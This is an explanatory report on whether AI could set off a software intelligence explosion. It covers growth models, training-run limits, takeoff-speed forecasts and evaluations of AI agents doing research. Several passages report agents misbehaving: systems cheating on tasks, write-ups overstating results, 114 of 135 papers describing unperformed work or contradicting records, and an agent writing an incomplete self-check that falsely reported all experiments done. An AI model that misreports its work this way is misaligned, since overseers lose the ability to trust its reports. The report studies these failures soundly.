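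Better algorithms could also reduce the need for data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Ho and others argue that most progress in algorithms has worked like having more data, because models learn more from the same text. If so, a shortage of text would be much less of a problem. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Some ways of improving data, such as filtering out bad web pages, probably produce gains only once. Others, such as building practice tasks for models, could keep producing gains, and AI can help build the tasks.

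AI research is well suited to automatic checking. An AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the resulting model is better. A shortage of text therefore might not stop AI from improving at AI research. But each of these tests uses experimental compute, so making up for a lack of data this way could worsen a shortage of chips. The checks also have to measure the right thing, and current AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks.

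Biology is harder because the feedback often comes from slow, expensive and unreliable experiments on living things. If a cell experiment takes three weeks and each round depends on the results of the last, an AI can complete only about 17 rounds a year, however fast it thinks. Running thousands of experiments at once would help it compare more ideas, but it would still have to wait three weeks for the results. A software explosion could therefore produce superhuman programmers and AI researchers well before it produced superhuman biologists.

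How long that gap lasted would depend on whether skills learned from checkable problems carried over to other fields. Companies could test this by training two copies of a model on the same human data, giving one much more practice at maths and coding, and comparing how well they planned biology experiments whose results neither had seen. If the extra practice made the model much better at biology, it would need fewer of those three-week experiments to make the same discovery. Companies could also publish how much they spend on each kind of data, since there are hardly any public estimates.

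## How fast could it go, and how far?

AI research has unavoidable waits, just as biology does. A better training method doesn't improve a company's AI researchers until the company has trained a new model with it. Ord calls the length of one self-improvement cycle the "generation time", by analogy with epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If the generation time doesn't shrink to zero, progress can still become very fast, but not infinitely fast.

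### Three shapes of growth

Growth is exponential if every doubling takes the same time, and faster than exponential if the doublings keep getting shorter. In the most extreme case, which Ord calls singular growth, a quantity passes every finite level before a fixed date. The table shows an example of each, starting from 1:

| Time | Exponential: one doubling a year | Faster than exponential: 1 doubling in the first year, then 2, 4, 8, … | Singular: doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, … |
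|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 years | 8 | 128 | 4 |
| 4 years | 16 | 32,768 | Infinite |
| 5 years | 32 | 2.1 billion | – |

After three years, the singular example is well behind the other two. A year later it is infinite, while the others never are.

In the standard growth equation, any growth faster than exponential is also singular, meaning that *A* becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord traces this to the assumption that the speed of progress rises as a fixed power of *A*. If the speed is proportional to *A* × log(*A*) instead, growth is faster than exponential but *A* stays finite at every date. This might happen if *A* counts AI researchers, and each of them gets slightly more done in a bigger group because they learn from one another. The range of such cases is narrow, since growth is singular even if the speed is proportional to *A* to the power of 1.001.

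### Infinity needs ever-shorter loops

Those equations treat improvement as continuous, but the loop moves in steps. If each step takes three months, there are 40 steps in ten years. Each step multiplies ability by a finite number, so ability remains finite, however large those numbers are. The same is true if the steps get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

Ord turns this into a theorem. Let Tₙ be the length of the *n*th turn and ΔAₙ the ability it adds. Then

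A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if ΣTₙ < ∞ and ΣΔAₙ = ∞

The total length of all the turns must be finite, while the total gain must grow without limit. Easily meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other.

Two of Ord's examples show that whether growth is singular has little to do with how fast it is in practice. In the first, the turns take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year and so on, and each turn multiplies *A* by 2^A. This growth is never singular, because those lengths add up to infinity. In the second, the *n*th turn takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to *A*. This growth is singular, but *A* takes about a century to become infinite. If *A* starts at 1 in both, then after just over two years it is more than 600 digits long in the first and about 3 in the second.

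Even if doubling times shrink towards zero, ability may never become infinite. Suppose that each turn takes three months, and successive turns multiply ability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from three months to six weeks, then three weeks, then eleven days, but ability stays finite because each turn still takes three months.

Ord concludes that nobody could confirm or rule out a coming singularity from limited data without strong assumptions about the curve's shape. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would look alarming, but the curve would stay finite if that pattern continued. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

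### Solomonoff's example with a floor

The series of doublings that take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on is Ord's simplified version of an older model. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that it would halve in two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. Spending on AI increased the number of artificial scientists. If a year's spending at the starting price bought as much research ability as all human computer scientists had, growth in the model became infinite in under 5 years. With a tenth of that spending it took about 11 years, and with a hundredth it took over 21. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but still thought the scientific community was likely to grow 100-fold within those 11 years.

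In Ord's version, computers become infinitely fast after four years. If no doubling could take less than three months, the first four doublings would be unaffected. They take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, so after 45 months computers are 16 times as fast as at the start. The fifth doubling would then take three months instead of six weeks, and so would every doubling after it, making computers 16 times faster each year. After four years, they would be 32 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast, and after five years, 512 times as fast.

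The floor prevents infinite progress but not an explosion. Even with it, computers improve 16-fold every year, a gain that took eight years at the original pace of one doubling every two years. Ord similarly warns that a steady tenfold speed-up would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, even though the curve would keep the same shape.

### How short can one turn get?

The possible loops vary widely in length. Ord estimates that developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades, while improving a model's initial training takes months and redesigning its harness can take seconds. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the rest stays the same.

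The most obvious limit on the speed of a software explosion is the length of a training run. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, put this at about three months for a leading model. Epoch AI found that training runs had lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and estimated that runs of more than about nine months would not be worthwhile.

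That upper limit exists because a company that starts later can use better algorithms and chips. If these improvements together make training *g* times as cost-effective each year, the best length for a run is 1 ÷ ln(*g*) years. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold for the same price, so *g* is 4.05 and the best length is 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast and chips not at all, it would be 33 days. Faster progress would push companies towards shorter runs, because a model that took nine months to train would be badly out of date before it was finished.

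If a new method halves the compute needed for training, a company can train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time. Davidson estimates that if models didn't have to be retrained, software would have to double about five times before its rate of progress doubled. Retraining raises that to six, because one doubling goes into shortening the training run, which delays the acceleration by only about 20%. In a much more explosive case, where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two.

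The delay is longer if AI research becomes automated suddenly, before companies have had any reason to shorten their runs. Davidson simulated this with algorithms that started out improving about ten times as fast as they did in early 2025. The table gives the number of months until ability became infinite in the model:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
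|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The simulations reach infinity because they have no minimum length for a turn. As Davidson says, real progress would hit some limit first, so the figures are best treated as rough estimates of how long an acceleration might last.

The column without retraining describes improvements that take effect almost immediately, such as better prompts and tools, or ways of running the same model more cheaply. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on a finished model, might also belong here. If these improvements were big enough, an explosion could happen entirely between two long training runs. Davidson therefore thinks an explosion is unlikely to be over within ten months unless these improvements are large or companies have already cut their training runs to a month or less.

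### Where it would stop

Ord sketches a plausible path for an explosion. At first, human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate. As AI takes over their work, the time needed to produce each new generation of AI falls, and growth is faster than exponential. Once that time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, the improvements get smaller and progress levels off. Until that last stage, the path assumes that each generation improves AI by a fixed percentage. If each generation added only a fixed amount, growth after the minimum was reached would be linear.

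The highest possible ceiling is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and it couldn't predict a chaotic system far ahead. But Ord lists several ceilings that AI could reach much earlier:

- The best possible silicon chip may do far less with the same resources than physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may be far worse than some other kind of program running on the same chips.
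- The available data may lack what an AI needs to learn some skills, especially knowledge that people can't put into words.
- The AI that starts the process may have limitations that its successors never overcome.

So an explosion might leave AI only somewhat better than people, and two explosions that began with different systems might end at different levels.

Some measures could even go to infinity without AI becoming very powerful. For example, the average time a system runs before making a mistake becomes infinite if the system becomes perfectly reliable, even if its success rate has only risen from 99.9% to 100%. Ord points out that METR's time horizon works similarly. An AI with an infinite time horizon could do a certain kind of computer task perfectly at any length, but it might still be poor at learning on the job or having original ideas.

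### Three years of progress in one?

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the speed and extent of an explosion in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation begins when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times the research labour. The company gets no more chips, and it never pauses to check that its AI is safe. Better software then increases research labour, as in the standard growth equation, but *r* falls steadily and reaches zero when software can improve no further.

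Davidson and Houlden assume that software and compute have each contributed half of recent AI progress. With a fixed number of chips, software has to improve twice as fast to keep AI progress at its old pace. Fitting three years of AI progress into one therefore requires six years' worth of software progress in that year.

They chose a range for each of the four main inputs and ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random:

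| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort (*r*) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Number of times the pace doubles when parallel research labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In 57% of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18%, at least ten years did. They round these figures to 60% and 20%, and warn against putting much faith in the specific numbers. The percentages apply only if full automation has already happened, so they are not forecasts for any particular date.

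The initial speed-up almost completely explains both results. Suppose that progress jumped at the start and then stayed at the same pace, without any acceleration or ceiling. Three years of progress in one year would take a sixfold speed-up in software, and ten years would take a 20-fold one. The probabilities of drawing values that high are 60% and 17%:

| Outcome | Davidson and Houlden's result | Result if the pace never changed after the initial jump |
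|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years of progress within 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years of progress within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years of progress within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the simulations that speed up roughly cancel out those that slow down, but the four-month results would be far lower without the feedback loop.

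Those four-month results are also the hardest to reconcile with a minimum generation time. At the median values, software doubles every 11 days from the start, and the main simulation lets each gain speed up research immediately. If training a new model took three months, only one new model could be finished in four months. Davidson and Houlden also ran a version that includes retraining, and the results hardly changed. But that version assumes that training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, so it has no minimum training time either. A minimum generation time is less of a problem for the one-year results, because a big enough initial jump could produce them without further acceleration.

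### How much of this is guesswork?

Davidson and Houlden drew on a survey of five AI researchers to estimate the initial speed-up. When the researchers were asked directly how much 900 times the labour would help, their answers implied software progress about 10 times as fast. When they estimated the gains from each source separately, the figure rose to 28. A simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

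The economic model and the simulation both assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experimental compute. If the elasticity were 0.5 and the two had equal weight, 900 times the labour would at most double research output. That speed-up is at the bottom of the assumed range, and AI progress would be no faster than before.

The median for *r* comes from a chain of adjustments. Davidson and Houlden start with 1.4, an estimate for computer vision, and double it because a more capable AI researcher is worth more than an extra copy of the old one. Improvements after initial training raise it from 2.8 to 4. They then lower it to 3 because experimental compute is fixed, to 1.7 because the scale of the hardware is also fixed, and to 1.2 because some of the remaining ideas will have been used up by 2030. Several of these steps are little more than informed guesses. Without the doubling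 for capability, the chain would end at 0.6, and progress would slow from the start. Davidson and Houlden also estimated *r* from savings in running costs alone and got between 1 and 2, but that estimate leaves out the reductions for fixed hardware and fixed experimental compute.

The distance to the ceiling is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10,000 times as many calculations as a human brain performs while learning over a lifetime. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore gain four factors of ten, give or take two. They think AI could also learn more efficiently than humans do. A brain has few experiences for its size, for example, and a trainee researcher spends only part of the day on relevant material. They estimate that overcoming these and other limits would add another four to ten factors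 of ten, for a total of 6 to 16.

By comparison, the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is just under three factors of ten. If the ceiling were that close, the simulated explosion would end after about three years' worth of progress. The assumed range also rules out 30 years of progress in one year. Davidson and Houlden think progress that fast would need a major new approach to AI, which their model leaves out.

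Some of their choices may understate how dramatic an explosion would be. The company would probably keep buying chips, and AI would probably speed up research before it could do all of it. In a version where AI's contribution builds up over five years, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 18% to 32%. But that version also starts further from the ceiling and assumes a higher *r*.

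Three years of AI progress is a lot. It took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and another three to reach o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model in early 2025. An intelligence explosion would start with AI that could already match top human experts at AI research. To illustrate six years of progress, Davidson and Houlden use a rough estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A company that began with 30,000 expert-level AIs thinking at 30 times human speed might end up with 30 million much more capable ones thinking at 120 times human speed.

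Modelling the process differently leads other forecasters to predict faster progress. The AI Futures Project focuses on how quickly AI's research taste improves. In its fastest simulations, improvements in taste are enough to make progress accelerate even if coding gets no better. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and he raises this to 30%. Davidson and Houlden give about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the one in *AI 2027*.

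### Fast and slow takeoff

People have argued for decades about the speed of an intelligence explosion, or "takeoff". In AI Impacts' summary of Bostrom's definitions, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Most of the explosions Davidson and Houlden simulate would be moderate on this scale. If training a new model takes even a month, a fast takeoff would have to come almost entirely from improvements that don't require one.

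Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later proposed a test based on the economy. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than the world economy has ever grown.

In this debate, a "slow" takeoff often means a smooth one. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that a smooth takeoff might reach superintelligence sooner than a sudden one. If weaker AI systems are already useful, they can speed up research and attract investment years before anyone builds a superhuman one. The disagreement is largely about how much AI changes the world before it surpasses people.

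Smooth progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where no single millimetre is much of a drop. Its example is an earlier model by Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of all human work, weighted by economic value, to all of it in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

By Christiano's test, a takeoff is fast if world output doubles within one year before it has ever doubled over four years. Even a smooth software explosion lasting two years could count as fast if it happened inside a few AI companies while the world economy was still growing at 3% a year, and output surged only afterward. Christiano became the best-known defender of the gradual view after Hanson, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three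 chance.

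## Can AI systems do AI research on their own?

Estimates of how fast an intelligence explosion would go usually start from AI that can replace a company's researchers. As of late 2026, no published test has shown that any system can do this. AI agents, models that use tools and work through a task by themselves, can do much of the engineering and have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. But they have done badly on whole research projects with an open question and no automatic way to score the answer.

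### How long a task can AI do?

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's time horizon, the most widely used measure of agents' progress. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that shows how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% success rate. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

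Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, lists the leading values by year:

| Year | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, the figure Tadepalli used, and 89 days since 2024. These rates mean growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year, so extending the trend gives very different forecasts depending on the starting year.

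Time horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. On METR's old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes when it changed its tasks and testing software. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, suggests that the recent speed-up came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and would probably fade once they could no longer expand it so fast.

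METR is also running out of hard tasks. It has 31 that take people eight hours or more, and has timed people on only five of those. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its list, and warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable. METR has not updated the list since, so it has no values for the models released in the autumn.

An AI with a time horizon of 12 hours can't necessarily do every research task that takes a person 12 hours. When GPT-5 was tested, its time horizon was about two hours. It succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of about that length and failed every time on another third. METR's tasks are also self-contained, and a computer can check the results. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders look at the quality of the whole result. According to METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain software projects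 would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests in a popular benchmark.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks inside the company. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The task length at which agents succeed half the time was therefore still below four hours in October, months after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours on METR's tasks. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

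Some of this gap probably comes from how the two organisations estimate human time. METR times people who are new to a task, like a freelancer on the first day. An OpenAI researcher who already knows the code might do a 12-hour METR task in much less time. The messiness of real work could easily account for the rest of the gap. Both sets of figures still show rapid improvement.

### What AI has done by itself

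*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Lu et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that uses existing models to carry out an entire research project. It proposes an idea, searches the literature, runs experiments and writes a paper. With the organisers' consent, its developers submitted papers it had written to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One scored above the average acceptance threshold.

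*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons not to read too much into this result. Only one of the three papers the developers submitted passed, and workshops accept weaker work than the main conferences do. Peer review is also very noisy. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Even so, the AI Scientist showed as early as 2025 that AI could complete every stage of a research project and produce passable work.

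In April 2026, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic reported a stronger result on a narrower problem. In their *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, several agents worked in parallel on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This matters for AI safety because people may have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents found better solutions than human experts. However, people had chosen the problem, and the agents could measure their progress by the strong model's performance. Kirgis and colleagues also describe the comparison with human experts as limited.

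Companies have started to use AI systems to develop their own products. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly loose prompt. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks.

The most impressive results are in mathematics. TheZvi mentions in *AI #190* that OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of problems at once in the autumn of 2026. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes AI-generated algorithms that OpenAI published that autumn. They multiply whole numbers and compute the Fourier transform, which is used throughout signal processing, in very slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps, where *n* is the size of the input. Most experts had thought *n* log *n* was the limit for multiplication.

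In November, OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform of *n* numbers can be computed in about *n* times the square root of log *n* steps, and no fewer, in the standard model of such calculations. For a million numbers, log *n* is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. The formula ignores constant factors, so we can't infer from it whether the new method would be faster on a real computer.

The same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The determinant and the permanent are two quantities calculated from a grid of numbers using almost identical formulas. The proofs show that, as the grid grows, the permanent takes vastly more additions and multiplications to calculate than the determinant. Aaronson notes that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that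 checks every logical step.

AI can solve math problems that the best human specialists could not, which is a good reason to doubt that it merely recombines what people already know. But mathematicians had already stated these problems precisely, and solving them didn't require experiments. AI research usually requires both finding a good question and running many experiments.

### Where it has failed

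Epoch AI ran a test closer to what a software explosion would require. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked models to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently developed, which the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

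Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores don't show whether they could have invented it. They still didn't fully solve the task, which suggests that making such a method work can be hard even for a model that starts with the basic idea.

Kirgis and colleagues say that Anthropic deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits applied in Epoch AI's test, its 2% score understates what the underlying model could do.

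Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, on whole research projects. They gave it the main research questions from two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles the data a model is meant to handle. The agent had six days for each project, with $3,000 to spend on running the model and further credits for experiments.

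The authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, though not because the agents couldn't do the engineering. The agents repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments, with help on only one bug in the software around the model. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about the engineering beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

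The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled the authors' own early approaches. But the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data and then gave up on them. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked for couldn't exist. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later did, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

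A second test of the data question used GPT-5.6 Sol with different software around it. This agent had the opposite budgeting problem and spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Like the first agent, it ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders might also have favoured their own approaches. Several of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are sceptical of imminent self-improvement. Still, their scepticism is unlikely to have caused these failures by accident, since the agents had the time and money to run better experiments and didn't use them.

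A larger test found similar problems in other sciences. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The scientists listed the conditions each follow-up had to meet to succeed. Nine AI agents, which saw all of these conditions in advance, each attempted every project. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an honesty check, usually because the paper didn't match its code, its numbers contradicted the records, or it described work the agent had never done.

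Meeting every condition is a harsh standard, and 128 of the papers failed to meet it partly because files and records were missing or inadequate. But 83 also missed the scientific targets.

### Does AI need a score to succeed?

Cunningham and colleagues expected AI to help most with work that is easy to check, and Kirgis and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. If an agent's work gets a score, the agent can try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that work. An agent choosing a research question can't do this, because it may take months to learn whether the question was good.

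Two attempts at nearly the same job fit this explanation well. Kirgis and colleagues cite a system called AIDE2, which improves the tools and instructions of an AI research agent, tests every change on benchmarks and keeps those that score better. AIDE2 outperformed human experts. They also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the software around their own agent, and gave it records of the agent's past failures but no benchmark scores. It made sweeping changes based on single examples and didn't fix the main problems. The limits on Fable 5 may have contributed, so the missing scores may not fully explain the difference.

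*Into the Unknown*, by Lee and colleagues, examined the records of 64 attempts by AI agents and found that the agents checked their own work too leniently in 58 of them. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four off the list that it ran. It then wrote a program to check for missing experiments, using the same incomplete list. The program reported that all 41 were finished, and the agent accepted the result.

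AI models can do much worse than people even on research tasks with a clear score. Epoch AI could measure the gain from a training method, and the models still fell far short of people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another example, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 managed about 1%. METR estimates very roughly that it costs people $2,500 to gain each 1%, so $10,000 of human work would have produced about 4%.

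The evidence is mixed even on this one challenge. Kirgis and colleagues cite a separate project by the company Prime Intellect in which agents beat a human baseline. METR's agents also started from a record that volunteers had already improved dozens of times, leaving few easy gains.

OpenAI's figures raise a different problem for the explanation, which implies that agents should be good at writing code because a computer can test it. Its agents succeed on 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involve writing code for running finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports that they succeed on 72% of technical questions, which often have no automatic check, and on 29% of tasks that involve building environments for training and testing models. Perhaps the questions are easier,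 while the code has to work inside a large existing system. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, and their choices may have changed as the agents improved.

AI also has some ability to judge research ideas. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI was better than people, in some situations, at predicting which ideas would work. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers were better at recognising bad papers than the agents were at fixing them. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right.

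The results in these cases may depend on how cheaply and reliably the AI's work can be checked. Lean can check a proof with certainty for very little money. A training experiment costs much more, and its result may be a fluke. In METR's speedrun test, the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. When an agent writes its own check, as Claude Fable 5 did, the check can contain the same mistake as the work. Differences in checking would also explain why a model might prove a famous theorem and still be unable to run a modest research project. But this explanation rests on a handful of tests, and the models that solved the mathematical problems were often newer than those that failed at research.

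One way to test whether a lack of reliable feedback holds an agent back would be to give it the same research project twice, once with a trustworthy score after every experiment and once without. If the score made little difference, the agent's problem would be something else, such as a lack of good ideas.

Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends largely on how far companies could get using only work that computers can score. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* predicts that such work will speed up some kinds of progress, especially in AI efficiency, but won't cause an explosion. Kirgis and colleagues are less definite in the paper itself, saying that the skills they tested might not be essential to AI progress. A company doesn't need its AI to write good conference papers if thousands of small, measurable improvements add up to a much better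 model.

### How much do we know about the newest models?

The failures described so far mostly involve models from the spring and summer of 2026. Lee and colleagues tested two newer ones, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which did much better than their predecessors:

| Model | Papers that passed the honesty check (out of 15) | Share of the scientists' conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 60% |
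| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 84% |

GPT-6 Astra also graded the papers, so it may have favoured its own work. But the improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 doesn't have this problem.

AI agents can improve a lot while still scoring zero on complete papers. If a project had 30 independent conditions and an agent met each one 84% of the time, it would meet all 30 only once in about 190 attempts. At 98%, it would succeed more than half the time. Real conditions aren't independent, but a few more improvements like those in the table could quite suddenly take agents from nearly always failing to often succeeding.

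Other evidence on the autumn models comes from the companies that make them. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes it as a system that can do well-defined tasks lasting several days under human direction. OpenAI's researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced people can solve in hours or days. According to Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, which FutureSearch cites, the model has not reached the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research.

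OpenAI also asked its staff where the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra came from, and they mostly credited people. Those working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some of those working on initial training said they had developed ideas together with AI, and one said an AI agent had suggested important ones. Staff generally thought they were still better than AI at choosing research directions, though one doubted this would last long.

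None of the tests of whole research projects described here included GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both released in November 2026. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with more papers and stronger models. Until someone runs such a test on the newest models, the summer's results are best read as a lower bound on what AI can do now. Agents that can't run a project alone may still speed up the people who can. TheZvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimates progress at Anthropic is already about twice as fast as it used to be.

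## Is AI progress already accelerating because of AI?

AI progress has probably sped up over the past year, at least at Anthropic, and AI is probably the main reason. The best evidence is METR's November 2026 assessment, which estimates that the company is now progressing about twice as fast as before. But most of the evidence behind that figure is secret, and a month earlier Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own. A doubling also doesn't show that the speed-up can sustain itself, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback was still too weak for that in mid-2026.

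### Code, productivity and progress

People who say that AI is speeding up AI research may mean that AI is writing a large share of the code, that researchers are getting more done, or that models are improving faster. Only faster improvement could turn into an intelligence explosion, and models may be improving hardly any faster even if AI writes nearly all the code.

An engineer who spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and the rest planning, reading results and talking to colleagues, would save eight hours if AI did 80% of the coding instantly. The engineer could then do 40 hours' work in 32, a productivity gain of 25%. If research depends equally on labour and experimental compute, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, then 25% more labour produces only 12% more research. If better software also accounts for half of AI progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, AI progress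 speeds up by 6%.

The same calculation for larger gains gives:

| Researchers' productivity | Research output | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 1.12 times | 1.06 times |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

These are immediate effects. They shrink as faster research uses up the easy ideas, unless productivity keeps rising.

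Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but hadn't significantly sped up its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

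Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be right if AI's contribution grew quickly during the autumn, but his remark is much weaker evidence than a measured index.

### How much more do researchers get done?

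Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not the quality.

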